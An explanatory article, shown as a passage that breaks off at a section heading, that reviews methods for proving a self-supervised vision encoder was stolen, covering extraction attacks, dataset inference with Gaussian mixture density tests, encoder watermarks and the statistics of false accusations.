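# Proving that a self-supervised vision encoder was stolen: dataset inference and encoder watermarks

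## How encoders are stolen and what an ownership test must show

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Images with similar content get embeddings that are close together, so someone who wants to recognise traffic signs or diseased tissue can train a small classifier on the embeddings, using far fewer labelled examples than they would need to train a network from scratch. Companies sell access to encoders and license copies of them. A good encoder is expensive to train but fairly cheap to copy. Since 2022, a small number of papers have proposed tests meant to let an encoder's owner, the party that trained it, prove that someone else's encoder derives from it. The tests fall into two families. Dataset inference looks for statistical traces of the owner's training images in the suspect encoder. Watermarking tests check for a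 secret behaviour that the owner trained into the original encoder.

### Training without labels

The encoders in question are self-supervised, which means that nobody labels their training images and the images themselves supply the training signal. Most of the encoders in this literature come from contrastive learning, and the standard version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR takes a batch of *N* images and alters each one twice at random, by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. That gives 2*N* altered views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and the remaining 2(*N* − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder maps every view to an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps the embedding to a vector *z*. Training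 then adjusts both networks so that the two vectors of a positive pair move together and the vectors of other images move away. For a positive pair (*i*, *j*) the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), and the sum runs over all 2*N* views except view *i*. The temperature, τ, is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss approaches zero when view *i* is far more similar to its partner than to any other view in the batch.

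The choice of alterations affects what the network learns. Crops of one photograph tend to share the same colours, so a network trained with cropping alone can match the views by colour and learn little about what the picture shows. Adding colour distortion prevents this. After training, developers discard the projection head and keep only the encoder.

Encoders have since grown much larger. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-supervised encoder from Meta with seven billion parameters that supports image classification, object detection, segmentation and depth estimation without changes to its weights.

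### Three kinds of theft

A thief can extract an encoder without breaking into the owner's systems. The thief sends images to the owner's paid service, collects the embeddings it returns, and trains a new network to produce matching embeddings for the same images. This new network, called a surrogate encoder, shares no weights with the original and may have a different architecture.

Encoders are unusually exposed to theft through queries because each output contains so much information. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) point out that a typical SimCLR encoder returns 2,048 numbers per image, while a classifier returns a label or a handful of scores. They copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, once from its embeddings and once from the labels of a classifier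 built on it. The copy made from embeddings reached 75.5% accuracy on the ten classes, compared with 66.9% for the copy made from labels.

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) compares the cost of training an encoder with the cost of extracting it. The encoder was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, which its makers had pre-trained with BYOL, a method related to SimCLR that uses no negative pairs. Pre-training took 72 hours on 32 V100 graphics processors, which would cost $5,713.92 at cloud rates. Extracting the encoder into a larger ResNet-101 cost $72.49, with $50 going to 50,000 queries and the rest to time on a single A100 processor. A ResNet-50 surrogate, trained on the original's answers to images from the STL-10 collection, nearly matched the original on STL-10 classification (94.6% accuracy against 94.8%) but did worse on CIFAR-10 (76.9% against 85.5%).

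If anything, the comparison understates the resources the owner used, because it counts one successful training run and none of the work that led up to it. Siméoni and colleagues report that pre-training the large DINOv3 model took 61,440 H100 GPU hours, while the whole project used roughly nine million GPU hours. The attack also remains relevant, as *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Tamber and colleagues copied commercial text-embedding models through their public interfaces and kept most of their retrieval performance.

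A thief can also take the encoder's weights directly. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers theft by cloud hosts to whom the owner uploads the encoder, by colluding administrators, and by malware. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) considers a customer who illegally passes on a licensed copy. In all these cases, the stolen encoder's weights are initially identical to the original's.

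A thief who wants to use the encoder rather than resell it will train a downstream classifier on it, perhaps fine-tune the encoder's weights on the new task's images, and put only the finished classifier online. In *ArmSSL*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of copy considerably harder to catch than a stolen encoder offered openly as a service. Outsiders can no longer see the embeddings, the adaptation may have weakened or erased any mark they carried, and the owner usually doesn't know beforehand what the classifier will be for.

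The literature uses "stolen encoder" for both extraction and theft of weights, which makes it easy to overlook that the two leave different evidence. After extraction, the only evidence is what a network trained from scratch has picked up from the original encoder's embeddings. After a theft of weights, all the evidence is present at first, and an ownership test depends on how much of it survives fine-tuning and can be detected from outside. A scheme that works well in one case may be useless in the other, so Jiang and colleagues treat defence against extraction as a separate line of research from their own.

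### What the tester can see

Access to the suspect encoder varies too. With the fullest access, the tester can run the encoder on their own machine and read or change its internal activations, the values the network computes between image and embedding. Chistyakova and Pautov's watermark requires this access. The tester overwrites some of the activations with a coded message, which no public interface allows, then runs the rest of the network and tries to decode the message from the embedding.

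If the thief sells the encoder as a service, the tester can submit images and receive embeddings but can't see inside the network. SSLGuard's watermark works with this level of access. If the thief puts the encoder behind a downstream classifier, the tester gets only the classifier's outputs, which may be a confidence score for every class or only the predicted label.

An arbitrator, a trusted third party that runs the test, can change the level of access available in a case. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) assumes an arbitrator "such as law enforcement" with full access to the owner's training data and to every encoder involved. That is a strong assumption for a first investigation, because an owner would presumably need some evidence gathered without that access before anyone compelled the suspect to grant it. A test that works on a classifier's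 outputs is therefore useful beyond its statistical performance.

### Why the methods for classifiers do not carry over

Ownership tests for ordinary classifiers existed before those for encoders. To watermark a classifier, the owner usually adds a trigger (a small pattern only the owner knows) to some images and trains the classifier to give them all a label of the owner's choosing. The owner can later test a suspect classifier on images with the trigger. If it repeatedly labels dogs as "aeroplane" when the picture has a certain coloured square in the corner, it is probably a copy.

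An encoder outputs embeddings rather than labels, so the owner cannot pick a target label such as "aeroplane" for the trigger. The owner could tie the trigger to a region of the embedding space instead, but the tester sees only the output of the thief's classifier, which the owner did not train. Lv and colleagues identify three difficulties: the owner plants the mark in embeddings but has to detect it in class labels; the thief's images may look nothing like the ones used for planting; and the thief's task may not include the label that a conventional watermark targets, just as a traffic-sign classifier has no aeroplane class.

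Dataset inference had a related problem because it was originally designed for classifiers. It measured how far the owner's training images lie from the decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's output switches from one class to another. Training pushes those images away from the boundaries, and copies inherit the effect. An encoder doesn't assign images to classes, so it has no decision boundaries, and the method had to measure something else.

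### False accusations and missed thefts

Nearly all the schemes end in a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the explanation that the tester tries to discredit. In an ownership dispute, it should be that the suspect encoder is independent. Dziedzic and colleagues, in the dataset inference paper, define an independent encoder as one trained without access to the owner's private training set and without any queries to the owner's encoder. *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* defines the p-value as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. When the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and declares the encoder stolen.

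The p-value is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, because that probability also depends on how likely theft was beforehand, which the test does not measure.

A false positive is an independent encoder that the test flags as stolen, and the false positive rate is the probability that an independent encoder is flagged. A false negative is a stolen encoder that the test misses. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, a correctly calibrated test run on a hundred independent encoders would flag about five as stolen. Medical researchers conventionally plan studies for a false negative rate of around 20%, according to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, but research on encoders has no comparable convention. A p-value above the threshold does not show that the suspect encoder is independent. Dziedzic and colleagues rightly call that result inconclusive, because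 a weak test often misses stolen encoders.

All this holds only if the test is calibrated, and no ownership scheme directly tests the hypothesis that the suspect encoder is independent. In dataset inference, the null hypothesis is that the suspect's embeddings of the owner's training images fit a statistical model no better than its embeddings of held-out images, which are of the same kind but which the owner never trained on. Chistyakova and Pautov's null hypothesis is that the suspect model carries no watermark. Rejecting either hypothesis supports an accusation of theft only if independent encoders satisfy that hypothesis and behave as the test assumes.

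A very small p-value does not show how often an ownership test would wrongly identify an independently trained encoder as stolen. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a watermarked encoder gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The calculation compares pairs of images, each with and without the trigger, so this p-value means that chance variation between images is very unlikely to have produced such a large difference. It does not measure how many independent encoders would show a similar difference for other reasons. Using more images makes the p-value smaller but does not test any more encoders. Measuring the false positive rate requires running the test on a number of independently trained encoders and counting how many are identified as stolen.

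### How much a clean record proves

The count is usually zero, and the number of encoders usually small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work through the same situation in medicine, where a new treatment has harmed none of the few patients who have received it. Suppose that the true false positive rate is π. The probability that *n* independent trials all pass without a false alarm is then (1 − π) multiplied by itself *n* times. If π is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which the probability of such luck has fallen to exactly 5%:

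$$(1-\pi)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. The results are sobering for small *n*:

| Independent trials, no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |

So clearing three independent encoders out of three is still consistent with a test that would accuse more than half of all innocent parties. It takes 59 trials without a false accusation to support the 5% rate that a threshold of 0.05 is supposed to guarantee, and 299 to support a rate below 1%. For larger *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which makes a paper's claims easy to check mentally. The true rate may be far below the bound. There may be excellent theoretical reasons to expect almost no false positives, but then the evidence for the low rate is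 the theory rather than the trials, and the theory deserves the scrutiny.

The formula also needs the trials to be statistically independent of one another, which is a separate requirement from each encoder being independent of the owner's. Several tests on one encoder do not meet this requirement, because a quirk of the encoder that sets off the test may well show up whichever classifier sits on top. The main comparison by Jiang and colleagues covers 42 combinations of training method, training data and downstream task, but only nine combinations of training method and training data, so it in effect tests nine unwatermarked encoders. With no false alarms, the upper bound would be 7% for 42 independent trials and 28% for nine. Even the nine encoders may not be fully independent, since they share three training datasets among them.

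Finally, the bound applies only to encoders like those tested. A test that never wrongly flagged encoders trained on unrelated images could still wrongly flag one from a competitor who legitimately collected images similar to the owner's.

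## Dataset inference from the density of embeddings

Dataset inference began as a test for classifiers. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) assumes that every copy of a model contains some information about the owner's training images, whether the thief took the weights or only sent queries. The method's main advantage over watermarking is that the owner can look for this information without having planted anything in the model, so it can protect a model that is already on sale.

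### Distance to a decision boundary

The classifier test compares how far training images and unseen images lie from the decision boundaries. A tester with full access to the suspect classifier uses gradient descent to find the smallest change to an image that would move it into each of the other classes. A tester who can see only the labels picks a random direction and changes the image along it in steps until the label flips. A small network turns thirty such distances for each image into a single score. The owner trains this network on distances from their own classifier, whose training images they know. A one-sided t-test then compares the average score of the owner's training images with that of unseen images.

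Dataset inference works mainly because it averages over many points. Maini and colleagues show why with a linear classifier and artificial data, in which a few coordinates carry the label and *D* further coordinates are noise with variance σ². After one pass over the training set, the classifier puts its training points further from the boundary than fresh points, by *D*σ² on average. For any single point, the noise is much larger than this difference. In their example, with 50,000 training points and 900 noise coordinates, guessing from one point whether it was in the training set is barely more accurate than a coin flip. A test that averages over the whole set errs with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

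Real classifiers are more complicated, but ten training images were often enough to detect a stolen one. On CIFAR10, with access to labels only, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴² for the owner's classifier and 10⁻⁴ for copies made by querying it. It was 10⁻²⁷ when the thief started from the owner's weights and fine-tuned them for five epochs (passes through the data) on 500,000 similar images. On CIFAR100, which is harder and has a hundred classes, the p-value for copies made by querying was 0.1 with ten images, so the owner would have to reveal more. The test did not flag either of the independent classifiers used as controls, one for each dataset.

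Encoders lack decision boundaries, and those trained contrastively also overfit less than classifiers do, which is harder to get around. Contrastive training shows the encoder a freshly cropped and recoloured version of each image every time, so the encoder's behaviour differs less between training images and unseen images. Dziedzic and colleagues report in the dataset inference paper that simple substitutes, such as the training loss and the distances between embeddings, did not separate the two groups well enough in their earlier work on extraction.

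### The density test step by step

They solve this by looking at where the embeddings lie as a group. The embeddings of images an encoder was trained on should form a slightly different pattern from those of unseen images, even when no single embedding looks unusual. The arbitrator tests a suspect encoder *f* as follows.

1. Split the owner's private training images at random into two parts, *D*<sub>P1</sub> and *D*<sub>P2</sub>. The owner's encoder has trained on both.
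2. Run *D*<sub>P2</sub> through the suspect encoder, scale each embedding to length 1, and fit a Gaussian mixture model to the results. This is a density made of several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread.
3. Run *D*<sub>P1</sub> and the held-out set *D*<sub>N</sub> through the same encoder, and compute the log-likelihood of each embedding under the fitted mixture. A high value means that the embedding lies where the embeddings of *D*<sub>P2</sub> are dense.
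4. Compare the two averages with a one-sided t-test, and declare the encoder stolen if the p-value is below 0.05.

With *K* clouds that have weights *w*, centres μ and covariances Σ, the log-likelihood of an embedding *h* is

$$\mathcal{E}(h) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

and the two averages are

$$u_P = \frac{1}{|D_{P1}|}\sum_{x\in D_{P1}}\mathcal{E}(f(x)), \qquad u_N = \frac{1}{|D_N|}\sum_{x\in D_N}\mathcal{E}(f(x)).$$

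The null hypothesis is that *u*<sub>P</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>N</sub>. In its usual form, the t-statistic divides the gap between the averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{u_P-u_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods in each group and *n* the number of images.

In a toy example with made-up numbers, an encoder returns a single number per image, without scaling to length 1. The mixture fitted to *D*<sub>P2</sub> has two equally weighted clouds, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. An embedding at distance *d* from the nearer centre then has a log-likelihood of about −1.61 − *d*²/2. Four images from *D*<sub>P1</sub> have embeddings at 0.2, 1.0, 9.4 and 10.8. Their log-likelihoods are −1.63, −2.11, −1.79 and −1.93, so *u*<sub>P</sub> is −1.87. Four held-out images have embeddings at −0.4, 1.2, 8.9 and 10.6, slightly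 further from the centres on average, and *u*<sub>N</sub> is −2.01. The gap of 0.14 gives *t* ≈ 0.75 and a p-value of about 0.24, so the test is inconclusive. With 100 images in each group and the same averages and spreads, *t* rises to about 3.8 and the p-value drops to about 0.0001. The encoder and the gap are unchanged, but the larger samples make the test sensitive enough to detect a gap this small.

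The held-out images must come from the same distribution as the training images, so the protocol has the arbitrator pool all the images and split them at random before the owner trains the encoder. An owner who trained without such a split can't easily create one afterwards. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that in language models even a slight mismatch between the two sets causes false accusations.

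### Results for owners, surrogates and independent encoders

Dziedzic and colleagues tried the test on three owners' encoders. Two were trained with SimCLR for 200 epochs, one on CIFAR10 and one on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and return 512 numbers per image. The third was a published encoder that returns 2,048 numbers per image. It was trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in a thousand classes) with SimSiam, a method similar to SimCLR that doesn't use negative pairs.

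To make the surrogate encoders, they queried each owner's encoder with images from various datasets and trained a new network for 100 epochs. They used a contrastive loss that treated the surrogate's and the owner's embeddings of the same image as a positive pair. The surrogates in the main comparison used up to 50,000 queries for the two small owners and up to 250,000 for the ImageNet owner. The independent encoders were SimCLR encoders trained on other datasets.

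The mixtures had 10 components for CIFAR10 and SVHN and 50 for ImageNet. For CIFAR10 and SVHN, the researchers fit the mixture on half of the training images and tested it on the other half. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 images for each step. They tuned these settings on the owner's encoder and on a network with random weights, which seems fair, since an owner in a real dispute would have both.

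The p-values in the main comparison, each an average over three trials, were:

| Encoder under test | Owner: CIFAR10 | Owner: SVHN | Owner: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own encoder | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸² | 2.8 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Surrogate, SVHN queries | 0.040 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Surrogate, CIFAR10 queries | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Surrogate, STL10 queries | 0.010 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
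| Surrogate, ImageNet queries | 0.0063 | 0.0098 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CIFAR10-query surrogate, shuffled | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CIFAR10-query surrogate, padded | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| CIFAR10-query surrogate, transformed | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0065 | 0.0085 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.075 |
| Independent, trained on SVHN or CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

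Every surrogate falls below 0.05 and every independent encoder above it, though the highest surrogate value (0.040) is uncomfortably close to the lowest independent one (0.075). By the bound for clean records, six comparisons without a false alarm still allow a false positive rate as high as 39%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the bound assumes independent comparisons and one CIFAR100 encoder served as the control for both small owners. False accusations seem most likely when an independent encoder was trained on images like the owner's, and none of these encoders were.

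The test most easily detects a stolen encoder when the thief queried with images from the owner's own dataset. For each owner, that surrogate has the lowest p-value of the four. For the CIFAR10 owner, the choice of query images matters more than the quality of the copy. The surrogate made with CIFAR10 queries reached 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR10 classification and has a p-value of about one in a million. The surrogate made with STL10 queries reached 86.8%, closer to the owner's 87.4%, but its p-value is 0.01. A thief presumably doesn't have the owner's private images, so the weaker results from other query datasets are more realistic.

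In the shuffled, padded and transformed rows, a thief disguises the surrogate's output by reordering the numbers, inserting zeros, or rescaling and shifting them. The test mostly resists these disguises because it fits a new mixture to whatever the suspect returns and never compares the suspect's embeddings with the owner's. Shuffling reorders the coordinates in the same way for training and held-out images, so the gap between the averages stays the same. The arbitrator sets all embedding lengths to 1, which removes the effect of rescaling. The p-values rise somewhat for the SVHN and ImageNet owners but stay well below 0.05.

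### Two scores for the closeness of a copy

Dziedzic and colleagues also measured how faithfully a surrogate reproduces the original encoder. They ran 20,000 of the owner's training images through both encoders and compared the embeddings in two ways, without training a classifier on top.

The cosine score is the average cosine similarity between the two embeddings of each image. Extraction raises it almost by definition, because the thief trains the surrogate to make the distance between those embeddings small, and for vectors *a* and *b* of length 1 that distance is √(2(1 − sim(*a*, *b*))). The surrogates scored between 0.39 and 0.95, and the independent encoders below 0.01. But shuffling the output lowers a copy's score to nearly zero as well, from 0.50 to 0.002 in one case.

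The second score estimates mutual information, a measure of how much one encoder's embeddings reveal about the other's:

$$I(f_v,f_s) = H(f_v) + H(f_s) - H(f_v,f_s)$$

Here *H* is the entropy, roughly how spread out the embeddings are, estimated from the distance between each embedding and its nearest neighbour. The last term is the entropy of the two encoders' embeddings joined end to end. The researchers rescale the result so that an untrained network scores 0 and the owner's encoder scores 1. Shuffling hardly affects this score, but in some cases the score hardly separates surrogates from independent encoders. With the SVHN owner, two independent encoders scored 0.90 and the surrogates scored 0.94 to 0.96.

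So neither score works as an ownership test by itself. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) later returns to the idea of comparing embeddings directly. It treats the two sets of embeddings as clouds of points and compares their shapes, so a thief can't hide a copy by rotating, scaling or moving the whole cloud. This method doesn't use the training data and instead tests for the resemblance that extraction creates.

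### More queries usually help, with odd exceptions

A surrogate made with more queries should be a closer copy and therefore easier to catch. For the ImageNet owner this holds in broad outline. The p-values, by number of queries and by the images the thief used, include the following:

| Queries | SVHN images | CIFAR10 images | STL10 images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.071 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
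| 10,000 | 0.079 | 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.060 | 0.32 |
| 30,000 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.011 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.063 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 0.0021 | – | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 250,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The test catches all four kinds of surrogate by 100,000 queries at the latest, which is under a tenth of the number of images in ImageNet. However, the p-value does not fall steadily as the number of queries grows. The surrogate made with 10,000 CIFAR10 queries has a bizarrely low p-value of 8.5 × 10⁻²¹, below that of the owner's own encoder, although its cosine score is an unremarkable 0.32. With 30,000 queries the p-value is back at 0.092, and with 40,000 it is 0.073, so the test misses both. The figure for 10,000 queries might be a misprint. If it is real, the test is much less stable than it appears in the main comparison. Dziedzic and colleagues do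 not comment on it.

The test misses small thefts, which matters less when the stolen encoder is of little use. A surrogate made with 10,000 SVHN queries to the ImageNet encoder supported only 60.8% accuracy on CIFAR10, against 90.3% for the original. But a surrogate made with only 7,000 CIFAR10 queries to the SVHN encoder matched the original on CIFAR10 (57.9% against 57.5%) and STL10 (50.9% against 50.6%), and lagged only on house numbers (69.2% against 80.5%). The test found no evidence of this theft (p = 0.47), even though the copy was as useful as the original to a thief who didn't need it for house numbers. The p-value fell to 0.006 with 10,000 queries and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 20,000, so the range of query counts that yields a useful but undetected copy is narrow for this owner. The SVHN encoder is weak, though, which makes it easier to match.

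### Fine-tuning erases the evidence

The most damaging results for the density test are in its own paper's appendix. The researchers took a surrogate of the SVHN encoder and trained it further on CIFAR10 images with the standard contrastive loss, as a thief might do to adapt it or to cover their tracks. Five epochs made little difference to the verdict, however many images they used:

| CIFAR10 images, 5 epochs | p-value | Effect size |
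|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.14 |
| 20,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.09 |
| 50,000 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² | 5.53 |

Then they kept the 50,000 images and trained for longer:

| Epochs on 50,000 CIFAR10 images | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² | 5.53 |
| 10 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.62 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.85 | −0.53 |

The test stops detecting the copy somewhere between 10 and 25 epochs. The effect size, the paper's measure of the gap between the two averages, shrinks at every step and ends with the wrong sign. The p-values do not follow the same order, which is unsurprising when there is no effect left to detect. The surrogates took 100 epochs to make, so the thief can remove the evidence with perhaps a quarter of that training.

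A plausible explanation is that the new training gives the encoder no reason to keep treating the owner's house numbers differently from other house numbers, so the already faint difference fades as the weights adapt to animals and vehicles. Maini and colleagues expected something like this for classifiers and weren't worried about it. They argue that a thief who fine-tunes on different data makes the copy more different from the original, but has to spend computation and may lose accuracy. The strength of that argument depends on how much computation and accuracy the thief gives up. Fine-tuning on fifty thousand small images for 25 epochs takes little computation, and the appendix gives no accuracy figures for the fine-tuned surrogates, so it's unclear whether the thief lost anything of value.

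Fine-tuning may threaten the owner's case less than this experiment suggests. The experiment covers one owner and one fine-tuning dataset, and it starts from a surrogate, which carries a weaker trace of the training data than the original encoder. A thief who took the owner's actual weights would start from a far stronger signal (2.8 × 10⁻¹²⁵ in the main comparison for SVHN), and Dziedzic and colleagues did not test how long that signal would survive fine-tuning. Still, their related-work section lists vulnerability to fine-tuning as a weakness of watermarks, and their limitations section does not mention that dataset inference shares it.

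### How far to trust the p-values

The main comparison and the appendix give different p-values for what look like the same encoders. For the SVHN owner's surrogate made with 50,000 CIFAR10 queries, the main comparison gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the appendix 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, although the two similarity scores are the same in both places. The CIFAR10 owner's own encoder has a p-value of 5.6 × 10⁻⁸² in one table and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the other. The p-values for the surrogates of the CIFAR10 encoder match exactly. The differences don't change any verdict. Perhaps some of the tests used different numbers of images, which would change the p-values a great deal even if the encoders were the same. The paper doesn't explain the differences, and a court would want to know which figures to rely on.

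Averaging three p-values is also a problem, because the average is not itself a p-value. When the null hypothesis is true and the test is exactly calibrated, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of three independent p-values then falls below 0.05 with a probability of 0.15³/6, or about 1 in 1,800. If the trials depend on one another, for instance because they share images, the probability can be as high as 10%. A threshold of 0.05 on the average therefore probably gives a much stricter test than the intended 5%, with fewer false accusations but more missed thefts. The average also hides how the individual trials went. The 0.040 for the CIFAR10 owner's weakest surrogate could come from three trials near 0.04, or from one at 0.12 and two near zero. Maini and colleagues handled repetition more carefully. They combined the p-values of 100 repeated tests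 with a harmonic mean, which is meant for p-values whose dependence on one another is unknown.

The "private" training data in these experiments all come from public datasets. This doesn't matter for CIFAR10 and SVHN, since the researchers controlled which encoders trained on which data. With ImageNet, it reveals a limit on what the test can prove. Thousands of people have trained encoders on ImageNet without using the published SimSiam encoder, and a working dataset inference test should flag all of those encoders, because it detects the influence of the training data. An owner can conclude from the test that an encoder was derived from theirs only if nobody else had the data, so an owner who trained even partly on a public dataset cannot draw that conclusion.

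### Later re-tests

The strongest reason for caution about the density test comes from *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025). The group, at Zhejiang University, had a slightly different goal, which was to show that a suspect encoder had trained on a particular public dataset. It ran the density test on encoders of its own choosing to compare the test with a new method.

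Ten of their encoders were published ones trained on ImageNet with six contrastive methods. Encoders trained directly on the data in question should be the easiest to detect, since the owner's own encoder nearly always gave the smallest p-value in the original experiments. The density test missed all ten, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.99. A SimSiam encoder with the same ResNet-50 architecture as the original study's ImageNet owner gave a p-value of 0.56, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues had reported 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

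Xie and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR10 using five contrastive methods, each with two architectures. They treated half of the training images as the owner's data. The density test flagged four of the 20 encoders trained either on that half alone or on all the training images. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it flagged 30%. It produced no false positives on either dataset, but few would be expected from a test that flags so few encoders.

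The density test did even worse on masked-image encoders, which learn by predicting hidden patches of a picture and have become about as common as contrastive encoders. In *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*, the same group (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained six masked-image encoders on a 50-class subset of ImageNet and six on a 100-class subset. The test missed all twelve, with p-values between 0.09 and 0.99.

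These results call for some caution because they are baselines in papers that promote a rival method, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Dziedzic and colleagues tuned the mixture for each owner, whereas Xie and colleagues list settings only for their own methods. Xie and colleagues also describe the density test as needing the embeddings of the entire dataset, and timed it at 10,014 seconds on ImageNet, against 293 for their method. The original test used only 200,000 ImageNet training images, so they may well have run a different version. They also report inconsistent p-values for what appears to be the same SimCLR encoder, 0.15 in one table and 1 in another. Even so, 38 misses among 42 encoders on ImageNet, its two subsets and CIFAR10 are hard to attribute to tuning alone. If the test needs such careful adjustment that another competent group can't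 get it to work on the easiest cases, an arbitrator would struggle with it too.

Embeddings do seem to contain information about which images an encoder was trained on. For some contrastive methods, *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) could identify training images from the embeddings alone. Xie and colleagues attribute the density test's failures to the fact that it models hundreds or thousands of numbers per image, most of which are unrelated to whether the encoder trained on that image.

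For contrastive encoders, Xie and colleagues use a replacement test in which the tester crops each image several times and measures how similar the crops' embeddings are, because contrastive training rewards that similarity on the training images. The tester also measures whether the similarities between different images stay stable under cropping. The tester then computes how far the training images exceed held-out images on both measures, and does the same for a "shadow" encoder that the owner trains on unrelated data. If the suspect encoder's gap is significantly larger than the shadow encoder's, the tester concludes that the suspect was trained on the dataset. The test classified every encoder correctly on CIFAR10 and ImageNette, and it needed only 0.1% of the training images to detect all ten ImageNet encoders.

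This method also seemed to withstand fine-tuning. The researchers took a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, added a classifier, trained the whole network on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100 for 50 to 200 epochs, and tested it using only the class probabilities. The p-values stayed between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸. But the method multiplies any positive gap by a constant, which was 10,000 for the CIFAR10 experiments, 0.1 for ImageNette, 1 for ImageNet and 5 for the fine-tuned encoders. The paper advises owners to choose the constant to suit their situation. An owner who can choose it after seeing the results can produce a false accusation, and the fine-tuning experiment included no innocent encoders that would have revealed one.

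The cropping method fails on masked-image encoders, so the group built another method for them. The tester trains a small decoder to predict the embeddings of hidden patches from those of the visible ones, and checks whether its errors are smaller on images from the suspect dataset than on held-out images. The decoder's errors on its own training images, measured first, are the baseline for both sets of errors. The method worked on 14 published ImageNet encoders, with p-values of 0.03 or less. Xie and colleagues then trained some of these encoders for another 50 epochs on photographs of food or of places, with the same masked-image loss as before, and the p-values stayed at 10⁻³ or below. A second experiment, described as fine-tuning for classification, is weaker evidence than that description suggests, because according to the appendix they trained only the added classifier and left the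 encoder's weights unchanged.

Fifty epochs is twice as many as it took to hide the SVHN surrogate from the density test, but the comparison favors the newer methods because they were tested on encoders that had trained on the images themselves, while the SVHN surrogate had learned only from another encoder's embeddings. Neither of the newer studies tested an encoder made by extraction, so it is still unknown whether the signals they measure pass from an original encoder to its copy.

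## When the suspect was trained on similar data: false accusations

Dataset inference is most likely to falsely accuse a competitor with similar data, such as a second company that trains on chest X-rays. The original experiments on classifiers did not include such a suspect. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, added one as a side experiment. They randomly split the CIFAR10 training images in half, trained the owner's classifier on one half and a stranger's classifier on the other, and ran the version of dataset inference that needs only a classifier's labels. The p-value was about 10⁻²³ for the owner's classifier and 10⁻¹² for the stranger's. A third classifier, trained on the CIFAR10 test images, gave 0.1. The test therefore flagged the stranger's classifier as stolen with very high confidence, although it was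 trained on none of the owner's images. Szyller and Asokan advise against dataset inference wherever owners can't guarantee that their data are unique.

In a follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue from theory and larger experiments that false accusations are inherent to the method. The experiments are more convincing than the theory.

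### The theorem for linear classifiers

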